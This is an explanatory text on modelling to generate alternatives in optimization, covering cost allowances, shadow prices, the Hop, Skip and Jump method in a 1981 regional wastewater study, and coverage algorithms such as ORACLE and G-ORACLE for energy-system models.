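Interviews offer more direct evidence of what people would accept. Trutnevyte cites earlier work in Switzerland in which stakeholders said they would accept 30 percent higher total costs if the energy system met other goals, such as environmental protection or energy independence. In 2016, Trutnevyte knew of no other evidence on this question and warned that people might not act as they said they would.

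### Is the percentage arbitrary?

Baader, Moret and colleagues (2023) report in *Streamlining Energy Transition Scenarios to Key Policy Decisions* that energy studies often allow 5 to 20 percent extra cost. Trutnevyte lists earlier studies that allowed 10 to 30 percent. These figures don't come from a theory.

How much extra cost a percentage allows also depends on which costs the model counts. Suppose the town's model also counted 300 for sewers that every plan needs, on top of the 100 for plan A's treatment works. A 10 percent allowance would then be 40 instead of 10, and would admit plans whose treatment works cost up to 40 percent more than A's. Trutnevyte measured the excess against total costs accumulated by the end of the period, and wanted researchers to test other definitions.

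The objection is correct about any single figure, but analysts can run the search at several allowances and show what each one adds, as Willis and Petraglia did. Buyers can then use the table to decide whether getting rid of navy beans is worth another cent a day.

Analysts can also let the people choosing a plan set the limit on extra cost. *Modelling to generate alternatives for the energy transition* (Finke, Esser and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for the Ruhr University campus. The researchers showed stakeholders the least-cost result, and the limit and the ways the alternatives should differ were then settled in discussion. This works best where a small group makes the decision and pays for it. A national government would find it much harder to identify the people whose limit should count.

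### When errors in the cost data exceed the allowance

An allowance of 2 percent can make sense even if the prices in the model could be wrong by 20 percent, because errors matter only if they affect the plans differently. If every food turned out to cost 20 percent more, the ranking of the diets would stay the same.

A modest error in one price is enough to change which diet is cheaper. The optimum contains 6.10 cents' worth of navy beans, and the first diet in the 2 percent search contains 4.00 cents' worth. If beans cost 10 percent more than in Stigler's figures, the optimum's cost rises by 0.61 cents and the alternative's by 0.40, to 11.47 cents each. If beans cost even more, the alternative is cheaper.

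This is a stronger objection to recommending only the optimum than to showing alternatives. In *What is redundant and what is not*, Lombardi and colleagues (2023) make the same point about energy plans, noting that some may cost no more than the supposed optimum once the real costs are known.

Errors can also make an alternative cost much more than stated. A diet chosen under a 10 percent cost allowance is a bad bargain if it relies on evaporated milk and milk prices double. As a remedy, Bergup and colleagues mention computing the near-optimal set under several assumptions and looking for plans that belong to all the resulting sets. *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (2021) similarly accounts for uncertain technology costs. Many studies skip this step. Baader and colleagues analyzed 441 alternatives for a fossil-free Europe and cautioned that they did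 not know how well these would hold up if the inputs were wrong.

The allowance covers both what people might pay for omitted benefits and possible errors in the data, and analysts often combine the two in one number. Better cost estimates would shrink only the part for data errors.

### Prices that would support a near-optimal plan

A government may prefer a near-optimal plan, but private companies build many power plants, and they build what they expect to be profitable. Trutnevyte gives two usual justifications for minimizing cost in an energy model. One is that the model represents a single planner acting for society, and the other is that a competitive market would produce the cheapest system. Under the second justification, a plan that costs more than the optimum needs an explanation of why anyone would build it.

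Shadow prices provide one. The shadow price of a constraint is how much the best achievable result changes when the constraint loosens by one unit. The nutrient prices that confirmed the optimal diet, such as 0.88 cents per thousand calories, were shadow prices. In an energy model that caps carbon dioxide, the cap's shadow price is a price per ton. *How regional differences in cost of capital influence the optimal design* (2019) explains that charging this price in a model without the cap gives the same result as the cap.

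Finke and colleagues apply this reasoning to MGA. Let w·x be the quantity that the search tries to reduce, such as spending on the optimum's five foods, and let μ be the shadow price of the cost limit. Moving the limit into the objective gives

> minimize w·x + μ(c·x − (1 + ε)C*)

The term (1 + ε)C* is the same for every plan, so it does not affect the choice. Dropping it and dividing by μ gives

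> minimize c·x + (w·x)/μ

This is the original cost problem with an extra charge on whatever the search avoids. If the search seeks more of something, w is negative and the charge becomes a subsidy. In the diet example, the rates at which the original foods disappear around the 10 percent limit imply a tax of about 25 to 45 percent on flour, liver, cabbage, spinach and navy beans. At the right tax in that range, the 10 percent alternative would cost the buyer no more than any other diet.

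Finke and colleagues use the same calculation to find the penalty or subsidy that would make an alternative power system a competitive equilibrium, in which investors recover their costs. This amount is also more concrete for policymakers than a percentage of total cost. They can ask, for example, whether the benefits of more solar power justify a particular subsidy per unit of capacity. Hajikazemi and Steinke report that Schwaeppe and colleagues used shadow prices of near-optimal plans to identify cost-effective sources of flexibility in energy systems.

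The charge may not be enough to bring about the chosen plan. In the diet of potatoes and beans, replacing a cent's worth of beans takes 1.9 cents' worth of potatoes, so the required tax on beans is 90 percent. At that rate, the diet with 8.1 cents' worth of beans costs the buyer as little as possible, but the original optimum, potatoes alone and every diet between those two cost the same. The government would need another rule, such as a limit on quantity, to single out one diet. The calculation also assumes a competitive market and a linear model. Where a project is a yes-or-no decision, there may be no price at which investors would choose the plan the government wants.

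## How to find plans that differ

To find different plans within the cost limit, the analyst needs a measure of how much a new plan resembles the earlier ones, for a solver to minimize. Brill's Hop, Skip and Jump (HSJ) method simply measures how much the new plan contains of anything used in an earlier plan.

### Hop, Skip and Jump step by step

HSJ has five steps:

1. Solve the original model to find the cheapest plan and its cost, C*.
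2. List the decision variables that are not zero in that plan. Call the list K.
3. Among the feasible plans within the cost limit, find the one with the smallest sum of the variables in K.
4. Add to K any variables that this plan uses for the first time.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no new plan appears, or until there are enough plans.

Step 3 is itself an optimization problem:

> minimize Σ xₖ over all k in K, subject to Ax ≥ b, x ≥ 0 and c·x ≤ (1 + ε)C*

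The constraints describe the near-optimal set and stay the same in every round, while the list K grows. If the original model is a linear program, every later problem is one too, so the same software can solve it. Brill, Chang and Hopkins presented HSJ partly as a way to extend what existing optimization packages could do. The search for diets that use as little as possible of the foods in earlier diets uses this method.

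The sum ignores every variable outside K, so a plan could contain things that nobody needs as long as it stays within the cost limit. To prevent this, Chang and colleagues added the cost to the objective, multiplied by a small number δ:

> minimize Σ xₖ + δ(c·x)

If δ is small enough, cost matters only when plans tie on the sum, and the solver then picks the cheapest of them.

Hopkins and colleagues adapted the idea to problems that consist of a series of decisions, such as finding a path through a network. They penalize repeated decisions instead of capping the cost. In their example the most expensive link costs 5, so after finding each path, they add 5 to the cost of every link it uses and solve the problem again. The first alternative path costs 8 and the second costs 11, and neither reuses a link. The third costs only 8, but the search found it after the path costing 11 because it reuses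 two links, and the penalties raise its total to 18. The total of cost and penalties never falls from one round to the next, so any further path must cost more, repeat more, or both. An analyst can stop when the total gets too high.

### The 1981 wastewater study

Chang and colleagues tested HSJ on a plan for a regional sewage system. The region has 15 sources of wastewater, and 12 of them are possible sites for a treatment plant. Fifteen possible sewer links connect the sources. Only one link can carry wastewater in either direction, and the model treats it as two sewers. This makes 16 sewers and 12 plants, or 28 facilities in total.

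Each facility has two decision variables, one for its capacity and one for whether to build it. The model needs the yes-or-no variable because even a small plant or sewer has a fixed cost. Fifteen constraints balance the flows. At each source, the wastewater produced plus the wastewater arriving must equal the amount treated plus the amount sent on. Another 28 constraints allow a facility to have capacity only if the region pays to build it.

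The only modeled objective is annual cost. The model assumes that every plant treats wastewater to the same standard, and it leaves out political, social and environmental issues. The cheapest plan costs $1.917 million a year and has six plants, four of which the constraints require in every plan. With an allowance of 10 percent, HSJ found two alternatives:

| | 6-plant plan (cheapest) | 9-plant plan | 11-plant plan |
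|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $1.917 million | $2.076 million | $2.108 million |
| Sewers | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Facilities present in only one of this plan and the closest earlier plan | | 23 | 11 |
| Total change in capacity from the closest earlier plan (cubic feet per second) | | 157 | 74 |

The 9-plant plan uses none of the cheapest plan's nine sewers, although one of its sewers connects the same two places as one of theirs and carries wastewater in the opposite direction. Since four plants are compulsory, only 24 facilities could differ between any two plans, and these two differ on 23, all except site 12, which has no plant in either.

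The last row of the table adds up the changes at all 28 facilities. The total can exceed the 79.5 cubic feet of wastewater that the region produces each second, because diverting one cubic foot can change the capacities of two plants and two sewers. Chang and colleagues put the largest possible total at about 210.

The plans also become steadily more dispersed because the search can reduce sewer capacity more easily than plant capacity. After the 9-plant plan, K contained all 16 sewers and every plant except the one at site 12. The region has to treat 79.5 cubic feet per second wherever the plants are, so the search could do little to reduce total plant capacity. It could still reduce sewer capacity by treating wastewater close to where it arises, and the 11-plant plan does this at every possible site but one. Chang and colleagues note that plans might not disperse this way in a larger problem,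 where the first few would use only a small share of the sewers.

A dispersed system costs more, but Chang and colleagues suggest that it could have advantages for water quality or for recycling wastewater in future. The search stopped here because all 28 capacities had appeared in some plan, leaving no unused ones to favor.

With an allowance of 5 percent instead of 10, HSJ found four plans instead of three, but they were more alike. The change in capacity between the cheapest plan and the next was 118 cubic feet per second, compared with 157 at 10 percent. With less money to spend, each round could bring in fewer new facilities, so the search took longer to run out of them. At 20 percent, HSJ again found three plans. One was the same 9-plant plan, and the last had a plant at all 12 sites. That last plan cost about 11 percent more than the cheapest, so nearly half of the allowance went unspent.

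HSJ can therefore run out of plans quickly in a small model, even when money remains. One remedy is to start again from a different plan. Chang and colleagues obtained ten plans in total from three starting points. They also suggest adding constraints that preserve the attractive parts of a plan. A council that likes the eastern half of a sewage system could keep it and search for alternatives to the western half.

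### Small changes to the search

The choice of variables in the sum can greatly affect the results. Chang and colleagues ran HSJ again on the yes-or-no variables, so that it minimized the number of reused facilities instead of their capacity. It produced the same 9-plant plan as before. The next plan differed from the cheapest one only in building a plant at site 12 to treat the wastewater there, instead of sending it to site 14.

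This happens because both plans have the same number of facilities. If no source splits its flow, each of the 15 sources has either a plant or one sewer leading away from it, so the plan has exactly 15 facilities. The 11-plant plan has 11 plants and four sewers, and the near-copy has seven plants and eight sewers. Each has only one facility that no earlier plan used, the plant at site 12, so both reuse 14 facilities and they tie. The small weight on cost then favors the near-copy. Minimizing capacity avoids the tie because a large sewer counts for more than a small one.

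Another version maximized the sum of the variables that earlier plans had not used. Unlike minimizing the ones they had used, this rewards waste. One of the resulting plans had the same nine plants as HSJ's alternative, but it sent 7.9 cubic feet per second from site 8 to site 9 and 1.0 cubic foot per second back again. The return flow only increases the sum. The plan costs about $9,000 a year more than HSJ's alternative.

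Chang and colleagues also tried to avoid a fixed cost limit, since an analyst rarely knows in advance how much variety extra money will buy. Their Fuzzy HSJ method gives each plan two scores between 0 and 1. The cost score falls from 1 at $1.917 million to 0 at $2.108 million. The difference score falls from 1, if the plan reuses no capacity from the list, to 0, if it reuses 119 cubic feet per second. The method then looks for the plan whose lower score, s, is as high as possible:

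> maximize s subject to Σ xₖ + 119s ≤ 119, cost + 191,000s ≤ 2,108,000 and the original constraints

The result is a compromise between cost and difference. In the first round, s reached 0.515 and the plan cost $2.010 million. Ordinary HSJ had found the same plan with a 5 percent allowance. Fuzzy HSJ produced five plans, including the optimum, and the most expensive cost 7.5 percent more than the optimum. But the analyst still has to choose where the scores reach zero. When Chang and colleagues moved that point for cost to $2.3 million, they got only three plans.

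### Random objectives and screening

Choosing plans at random is a simpler way to get variety, but most random plans are infeasible or too expensive. Chang and colleagues estimated that about one random choice of plant sites in 128 would lead to a plan within the 10 percent limit. Even an analyst who knew about the four compulsory plants would succeed only about once in eight tries.

They therefore made the objective random instead of the plan. The computer draws a few decision variables at random and finds the near-optimal plan that makes their sum as large as possible:

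> maximize Σ xₖ over a randomly drawn set of k, subject to Ax ≥ b, x ≥ 0 and c·x ≤ (1 + ε)C*

The constraints are the same as in HSJ, so every plan is feasible and affordable. In the wastewater study, each run drew four of the 28 capacities. Ten runs produced nine different plans, because two different draws led to the same one. Runs do not depend on earlier plans, so the analyst can ignore repeats and continue as long as necessary. The disadvantage is that random draws may miss some capacities. In ten runs, each capacity has about a one in five chance of never being drawn.

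The third approach is to generate many plans first and pick out the different ones afterwards. Chang's dissertation, *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Environmental Planning Problems*, calls this generating and screening. It uses the search that solvers run on yes-or-no decisions. A solver fixes the decisions one at a time, which produces a tree of partial plans, and abandons any branch that is bound to cost too much. It can report every complete plan it finds along the way.

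In the wastewater study, the solver explored 278 points in the tree and reported 32 plans within the 10 percent limit. Many were nearly the same. Eight pairs used the same plant sites and differed only in where some of the wastewater went. A short program compared every pair of plans and put the most different ones first. Chang and colleagues kept the top ten.

Screening can only select from plans the solver reported, and the 32 it reported were not the whole near-optimal set. The solver stopped exploring a branch as soon as it found a complete plan there. The 32 plans cost at most 6.2 percent more than the optimum, so they did not include the 9-plant and 11-plant plans, which cost 8 and 10 percent more.

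| | HSJ | Random objective | Generating and screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 3 | 9, plus 1 repeat | 10 kept of 32 |
| Most expensive plan, compared with the optimum | 10% more | 5.3% more | 6.2% more |
| Average computer time per plan | 2.7 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| What varied most | How centralized the system is | Where the facilities are | Part of the system, with the rest fixed |

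The last row matters most to a planner. HSJ produced some systems with few plants and long sewers and others with many plants and few sewers. The random method produced systems that had similar numbers of plants and sewers but put them in different places. Generating and screening tended to rearrange one part of the region and leave another unchanged. Its four most different plans all handled sites 12, 13 and 14 in much the same way, probably because plans from nearby branches of the tree share their earlier decisions.

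The omitted objective determines which kind of variety is useful. If residents object to living near a treatment plant, the number of plants affects how many neighborhoods are unhappy, and their locations affect which ones. HSJ's plans would be more helpful for comparing numbers of plants, and the random plans for comparing locations.

Judged by distance alone, HSJ did best at the start: no other method produced two plans as far apart as its 6-plant and 9-plant plans. But the ten plans it found from three starting points were only about as varied overall as the ten random ones. The screened plans were considerably more alike than either set. HSJ is therefore a good choice for finding two or three contrasting plans, but choosing objectives at random works nearly as well for finding ten.

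Chang and colleagues warned that the outcomes of this single example could not be generalized. Chang and Liaw (1984) designed a more systematic test in *Evaluation of Methods for Generating Alternatives to Regional Wastewater Treatment Systems*. They identified the feasible plans that met the cost target among all combinations of plant sites, grouped similar plans, and scored each method by the share of groups it reached. A method that finds only two extreme plans scores poorly on this test, however far apart they are.

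### How to measure a difference

Suppose that plan x and plan y assign the amounts xₖ and yₖ to each decision variable k. There are three common ways to measure how far apart the plans are:

- **Count:** the number of variables that one plan uses and the other does not.
- **Sum of absolute differences:** Σ|xₖ − yₖ|, the total change across all variables.
- **Euclidean distance:** √Σ(xₖ − yₖ)², the length of a straight line between the plans in decision space.

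Chang and colleagues compare the last two with a small example, which also works for the count. The example has two decision variables, which could be the capacities of treatment plants at two sites. Plan A is (0, 10), with a plant only at site 2. Plan B is (0, 0), with no plant at either site. Plan C is (5, 5), with a smaller plant at each site.

| Pair of plans | Count | Sum of absolute differences | Euclidean distance |
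|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| A and C | 1 | 10 | 7.07 |
| B and C | 2 | 10 | 7.07 |

B and C are the most different pair by the count, and A and B are by Euclidean distance. By the sum, all pairs are equally different. Euclidean distance squares each change, so one large change outweighs several small ones with the same total. The count ignores size, so if one plan sets a variable to 5 and another sets it to 1,000, it treats the two values as the same.

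Chang and colleagues tried both the sum and Euclidean distance on a small land-use problem, saw similar patterns, and chose the sum arbitrarily for their other work. Using a count instead of the sum did change which wastewater plans passed screening. When they ranked the 32 plans by the number of differing facilities instead of the change in capacity, only six of the top ten plans remained in the top ten.

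Variables in different units cause a further problem. Adding a plan's capacities to its yes-or-no decisions, for example, makes sense only after someone decides how much capacity is equivalent to one extra plant. Chang and colleagues thought this would be hard to decide before seeing any alternatives, and used one kind of variable at a time.

None of the three measures accounts for geography. Moving a treatment plant to the next site along the river counts as much as moving it across the region, if the capacities are the same. Chang and colleagues therefore also compared maps of the plans by eye. For routes, Hopkins and colleagues suggest measuring the area between two paths on a map. Two highways one block apart may share no road but run through the same neighborhood, and the area between them would be small.

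### Whether different decisions have different consequences

MGA searches for distance in decision space because it has no data on the omitted objectives. There is a good mathematical reason to avoid plans that are close together. Suppose that each unit of capacity at site k exposes gₖ households to bad smells, so that a plan exposes g·x households in total. For any two plans x and y,

> |g·x − g·y| ≤ (largest gₖ) × Σ|xₖ − yₖ|

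If no site exposes more than 3 households to smells per unit, two plans that differ by 10 units can differ by at most 30 exposed households. Ten near-copies of the optimum would therefore do about equally well or badly on smells. This kind of limit applies only to goals where small changes to the plan cause small changes in the outcome. It would fail for someone who objects to any plant beside a school, however small.

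Plans that are far apart may still have the same effects, so the inequality does not hold in reverse. In the small example, if all the households live near site 1, plans A and B expose nobody, even though they are the farthest apart by the Euclidean measure. Only plan C would bother anyone. Whether distant plans have different effects therefore depends on the problem.

The Illinois group's land-use work gives some reason to hope that plans generated to be different will also differ on omitted objectives. Brill, Chang and Hopkins compared their plans for the regional planning commission by eye and with simple measures. The maps differed drastically, but this is only indirect evidence about omitted objectives, since people may not care about what changed. However, Chang and colleagues report that in a 1979 test on a hypothetical land-use problem, HSJ's plans also differed on an issue outside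 the model.

Hopkins and colleagues give a more detailed example from the Hickory Creek watershed in Illinois. Their model assigned a land use to each part of the watershed, ranging from farmland and recreation to dense housing. It maximized economic rent (roughly what the land earns) minus flood damage. They then penalized repeating the optimum's land uses and solved the model again. The alternative changed all but two of the land uses and lowered economic rent by 11 percent. It also raised the flow out of the watershed from 20,000 to about 26,000 cubic feet per second.

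The objective counts flood damage inside the watershed but not downstream, where the extra water would go. In this case, different decisions did affect something the model omitted, but in the wrong direction, since people downstream would prefer the optimum. The alternative was still informative because it showed that land use in the watershed could change the outflow by nearly a third. The next alternative lowered economic rent by 41 percent and still repeated many earlier land uses, so the search soon stopped finding plans that were both good and different.

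The same researchers describe how the assumption can fail. Suppose a reservoir's operators decide how much water to release each month. People along the river want a steady flow, but the model omits this objective. One plan releases 200 cubic feet per second every month and another releases 400. They differ in every decision, but both are perfectly steady. A plan that alternates between 200 and 400 shares half its decisions with each of them but is much less steady. The two plans that differ most are therefore equally good on the omitted objective, while a plan closer to both is worse.

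Hopkins and colleagues point out that a real river might not allow both a plan with only low flows and one with only high flows. Physical limits like this could make a simple count of different decisions good enough for some problems. For other problems, an analyst who suspects that steadiness matters can measure how much the plans differ in variance instead. An analyst worried about congestion can penalize a new route for sharing intersections as well as roads with an earlier one.

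To use such measures, someone must at least suspect what the model has left out. If nobody does, the analyst can only vary the decisions in more than one way, for instance by using HSJ to find plans that differ in centralization and random objectives to find plans that differ in location.

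## How much of the near-optimal set has been seen

However an analyst measures difference, a search returns a short list of plans from a near-optimal set that usually contains infinitely many. Coverage is how much of that set the list represents. Poor coverage does little to weaken a claim that something is possible. If the list includes one affordable plan with no treatment works on the riverfront, the town can avoid the riverfront. But if all ten plans on a list use the riverfront, the search may still have missed an affordable plan that avoids it.

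Energy studies often claim that a feature is unavoidable. *Modelling to Generate Continuous Alternatives* (Lau, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common way to summarize alternatives by sorting their features into "must-haves," "must-avoids" and "real choices." A must-have appears in every plan on the list, so the label is reliable only to the extent that the list covers the near-optimal set. A planner who saw only the four most different screened plans from the 1981 wastewater study could have mistaken their shared handling of sites 12, 13 and 14 for a requirement.

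An analyst can check a single must-have with one more run of the model, by minimizing the feature within the cost limit. The result is the least of that feature any affordable plan can have. Hajikazemi and Steinke did this for eight technologies in a model of Europe's power system with a 5 percent allowance. Onshore wind is a must-have in that model because it ranged from 236 to 535 gigawatts (GW), while floating offshore wind is optional because it ranged from 0 to 78 GW.

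Such ranges do not show which combinations are possible, and Lau and colleagues warn that readers may think they can pick any value from each range at once. In the diet of potatoes and beans, a 10 percent allowance permits 3 to 5.65 cents' worth of potatoes and 8.1 to 10.75 cents' worth of beans. But the two lowest amounts together cost 11.1 cents, which is less than the cheapest adequate diet, so they cannot make up an adequate diet.

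### Why a search cannot visit every corner

In a linear model, the near-optimal set has flat sides and every plan in it is a mix of the plans at its corners, so an analyst who knew all the corners would know the whole set. The potato-and-bean set has only three corners, but the number can grow quickly as the model gets more variables. If each of n quantities could vary independently between a minimum and a maximum, the set would be a box with 2ⁿ corners.

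The number of directions to search also grows with the number of quantities. If each search can push a quantity up, push it down or leave it out, n quantities give 3ⁿ − 1 possible searches, not counting the one that leaves them all out.

| Quantities | Searches to find each minimum and maximum | Corners of a box | Searches for more, less or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 16 | 256 | 6,560 |
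| 28 | 56 | 268 million | 23 trillion |

Even the searches in the last column can miss corners, because some corners are best only for intermediate weights, such as a weight on wind that is twice the weight on solar.

Pedersen, Victoria and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems*, estimate that an advanced energy model has around 100 investment variables and around a million variables in total, including those for hourly operation. To keep the problem manageable, analysts add the variables up into a few totals, such as a continent's wind capacity, and explore only those. Coverage then refers only to the totals. Two plans with the same total can put the turbines in different regions, so an analyst could map the totals completely and still know little about who would live near a wind farm.

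### Building a hull around the plans

Pedersen and colleagues developed a method called Modeling All Alternatives, which maps the set of affordable totals. The first phase looks for its boundary:

1. Find the cheapest plan and set the cost limit.
2. Minimize and maximize each total within that limit.
3. Compute the convex hull of the resulting plans, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all.
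4. From each flat face of the hull, search in the direction that points straight outward.
5. If this finds a plan beyond the face, add it and return to step 3. Otherwise, the face is part of the true boundary.

The search ends when no face of the hull moves. For a complicated set this could take too long, so the analyst can stop once the hull's volume is barely growing.

The second phase fills the hull with plans. The computer cuts the hull into simple pieces (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and draws a number of plans from each piece in proportion to its volume. To draw a plan from a triangle, it picks two random numbers between 0 and 1, say 0.2 and 0.7. These split the interval into lengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which become the weights of the triangle's three corners. In the potato-and-bean triangle, if the optimum gets the weight 0.2 and the corner with the most potatoes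 gets 0.5, the diet has 4.3 cents' worth of potatoes and 9.2 of beans.

Pedersen and colleagues tried the method on a model of electricity in 30 European countries. Plans had to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 95 percent from 1990 levels and could cost up to 10 percent more than the cheapest plan. The first phase took 244 runs of the model, compared with 12 for a search that only minimized and maximized each total. The second phase drew 500,000 plans at more than 100,000 a minute.

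Computing the hull is the bottleneck. With ten totals, the computing time grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of plans, so doubling the number of plans makes it about 32 times as long. Pedersen and colleagues could not go beyond ten totals on a machine with 64 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025) puts the practical limit at about eight totals. The method also relies on mixing plans, so it does not work for models with yes-or-no decisions.

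The geometry of the 500,000 plans does not support Pedersen and colleagues' suggestion that values found in many of the plans are more robust and more likely to come about, because more configurations achieve them. In the potato-and-bean triangle, half of all evenly drawn diets contain less than 3.8 cents' worth of potatoes, although the range runs up to 5.65 cents, only because the triangle is widest where potatoes are fewest. This has no bearing on how many potatoes people will buy. The count also leaves out the many ways of distributing each total among countries, which Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge they did not calculate. Lau and colleagues doubt that such frequencies have any practical meaning for decisions.

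### Bounds from inside and outside

The hull of the plans found so far lies inside the near-optimal set, and its volume does not show how much of the set is still missing. The volume also stops growing when a search keeps returning similar plans, so the search can look finished while parts of the set remain unexplored.

Turan and colleagues addressed this with ORACLE, an algorithm that bounds the near-optimal set between an inner and an outer shape. The inner shape is the hull of the known plans, so every plan in it is near-optimal. The outer shape contains every plan that the searches so far have not ruled out. Each search can shrink the outer shape. For example, if a search shows that no near-optimal plan can have more than 10 GW of wind power, the analyst can discard everything above 10 GW.

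ORACLE repeats four steps:

1. Find the point in the outer shape that is farthest from the inner one. This is the trial point, and its distance is the gap.
2. Stop if the gap is small enough.
3. Run the full model to find the near-optimal plan closest to the trial point.
4. Add this plan to the inner shape. If the trial point is not itself affordable, cut it off the outer shape.

In the potato-and-bean problem, the cheapest diet and the diets that minimize and maximize each food give the inner shape all three corners of the true set. The outer shape, bounded by the range of each food and the cost limit, still includes an impossible diet with 3 cents' worth of potatoes and 8.1 cents' worth of beans. ORACLE uses this diet as the trial point. The closest near-optimal diet has about 0.9 cents' worth more of each food and lies on the calorie line, so ORACLE cuts the outer shape along that line,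 which makes the two shapes coincide.

The gap has a simple definition:

> d = max over z in the outer shape of [min over y in the inner shape of (largest |zₖ − yₖ| over all totals k)]

A gap of 0.1 GW means that for every near-optimal plan, some mix of known plans matches each total to within 0.1 GW. An engineer can judge whether 0.1 GW matters, which is harder to do with a percentage of an eight-dimensional volume.

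Turan and colleagues tested ORACLE on a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050, with a 10 percent allowance. They explored six totals: solar, wind, nuclear, coal with carbon capture, gas with carbon capture, and gas without it. The gap fell to 1 GW after 30 rounds and to 0.1 GW after 144. The model solves in under a minute, and the whole run took just under four and a half hours. None of five other methods reduced its gap to 1 GW in 200 rounds.

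However, those gaps measure what each method could prove, and some methods had found much more than that. Turan and colleagues also compared the inner shapes with ORACLE's finished map:

| Method | Gap it could prove | Distance from the finished map |
|---|---|---|
| ORACLE, 144 rounds | 0.1 GW | 0.1 GW |
| Each minimum and maximum, then random weights, 200 rounds | about 4.5 GW | about 0.8 GW |
| Random weights, 200 rounds | about 4.5 GW | about 0.8 GW |
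| Random choice of more, less or neither, 200 rounds | about 4.5 GW | about 2 GW |

Random searches are therefore better than their provable gaps suggest, but an analyst who used only a random search couldn't know this. Turan and colleagues recommend computing the gap even when another method generates the plans.

### What other comparisons found

Hop, Skip and Jump did worst in the Swiss test. Its gap barely changed in 200 rounds, probably because each search direction depends on the earlier ones and the plans stay in one part of the set. SPORES, which combines a similar penalty with searches for minimums and maximums, improved quickly and then stalled.

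*Measuring exploration* (Lau, Patankar and Jenkins, 2024) had already compared four existing methods on models that plan new power capacity. Turan and colleagues report that Hop, Skip and Jump covered little volume in that comparison too. This is consistent with its good results in the wastewater study, since two plans can be very far apart and still leave most of the set unexplored.

Volume is hard to measure when there are many variables. According to Turan and colleagues, Lau and colleagues estimated it by projecting the plans onto each pair of axes and adding up the areas, but this sum does not always rise when the volume does. For example, a cube has sets of four corners in which no two share an edge. The hull of such a set fills the whole square when seen from the front, the side or above, but it contains only a third of the cube's volume. Charts that plot technologies two at a time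 can likewise look full when much of the set is missing.

The choice of what to vary also affects which plans a search finds. Lombardi and colleagues concluded in 2023 that no realistic amount of computing would be enough to find the full variety of technologies and locations in a large energy model. With a fixed number of plans, a search that finds more variety in technologies finds less in locations. Two of their four search strategies missed an affordable plan with little bioenergy and widely spread wind farms. A planner who relied on either strategy could have wrongly told residents that using less bioenergy required concentrating the wind farms.

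A small gap in ORACLE's map would not have prevented that mistake if the map covered only national totals. Somebody must first decide to explore the spread of wind farms. Where a thorough search would take too much computing, Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives*, want analysts to limit their claims to what their search supports. For example, a small search can support "none of our 20 plans avoids new gas plants" but not "gas plants are unavoidable."

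### Faster ways to search

ORACLE's first step becomes slower as plans accumulate. It must find the trial point farthest from the inner shape, which requires finding the inner point closest to each candidate. ORACLE solves this as a problem with yes-or-no variables, and every new plan adds more of them.

Instead of solving that problem, G-ORACLE, which Hajikazemi and Steinke introduced in 2026, measures the distance from each corner of the outer shape to the inner shape and takes the largest. This works because any point in the outer shape is a weighted average of its corners. Since the inner shape has no dents, the point's distance to it is at most the same weighted average of the corners' distances, so no point can be farther away than the farthest corner.

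The list of corners can be long, but most of it carries over from one round to the next. G-ORACLE also has a quick test for whether a new plan could have brought the inner shape closer to a corner. In the paper's experiment, the test avoided 98.7 percent of the distance calculations for corners that remained from the previous round.

Hajikazemi and Steinke tested G-ORACLE on a model of electricity in 34 European countries, with about 2.7 million variables. They explored eight totals, six for generation and two for storage, with a 5 percent allowance. They stopped when the gap fell to 4 percent of each total's range, which took 247 rounds. Finding the trial points took at most 7 seconds a round and 333 seconds in all. ORACLE's method of finding them took more than eight hours in round 94 alone, when the gap was still 7.7 percent.

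Running the energy model twice a round takes up most of the remaining time. The median times were 232 and 159 seconds, or roughly 27 hours over the whole search. The result is also much coarser than the Swiss one. Four percent of the range is about 12 GW for onshore wind and 44 GW for fixed solar panels. A planner could rely on this map for Europe's broad choices, but not for decisions about a particular power station.

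Rounding errors can make the gap look smaller than it is. Hajikazemi and Steinke compared two fast ways of listing corners with an exact calculation that took 41.5 hours. The one they recommend missed at most 0.67 percent of the corners, and its gap was almost identical to the exact one. The other had lost 88 percent of the corners by the last round. It understated the gap in 66 rounds, by up to 0.33 percentage points, which could end a search too early.

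The exact calculation found 138,817 corners in the last round, far fewer than the theoretical maximum of 2.7 billion for an outer shape with that many sides. Nobody yet knows whether the number of corners stays manageable with many more than eight totals.

Another way to save time is to speed up each run of the model. Successive searches have the same constraints and differ only in their objectives, so solving each one from scratch repeats a lot of work. The Funplex algorithm extends the simplex method to handle many objectives with little repetition. On a simple linear model of an energy hub, it was five times faster than existing methods and mapped the near-optimal set better. But it keeps a full table of the problem in memory, which may make it impractical or numerically unstable for large models.

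### Bracketing a goal that the model omits

Inner and outer shapes are also useful when someone raises a new goal after the search has finished. Suppose the goal is to minimize g·z, where z is the list of totals and each gₖ is the harm from one unit of total k. A larger set can only have an equal or lower minimum, so

> lowest g·z in the outer shape ≤ lowest g·z in the near-optimal set ≤ lowest g·z in the inner shape

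The town can choose a plan that achieves the number on the right, and no affordable plan can beat the number on the left. Suppose that cooking takes 2 units of fuel for each cent's worth of potatoes and 3 for each cent's worth of beans. Before ORACLE cuts off the impossible diet, the lowest fuel use in the outer shape is 2 × 3 + 3 × 8.1 = 30.3 units, so no near-optimal diet can use less than that. The lowest in the inner shape is 34.5, for the cheapest diet. After the cut, both numbers are 34.5.

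The gap d limits how far apart the two numbers can be. Take the best point in the outer shape. Some point in the inner shape differs from it by at most d on every total, so its harm is greater by at most d|gₖ| for each total k. Therefore

> width of the bracket ≤ d × Σ|gₖ|

Pedersen and colleagues assume that a gigawatt of onshore wind takes up 50 square kilometers and a gigawatt of solar takes up about 7. With a gap of 0.1 GW, as in the Swiss test, the bracket for the land under new wind and solar plants is then at most 5.7 square kilometers wide. With a gap of 4.5 GW, it could be as wide as 256 square kilometers.

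The same method gives upper and lower bounds on a goal's worst value, which people can use to judge whether that goal should affect their choice. If the near-optimal plans that use the least and most land differ only slightly in land use, it is no reason to prefer one plan over another.

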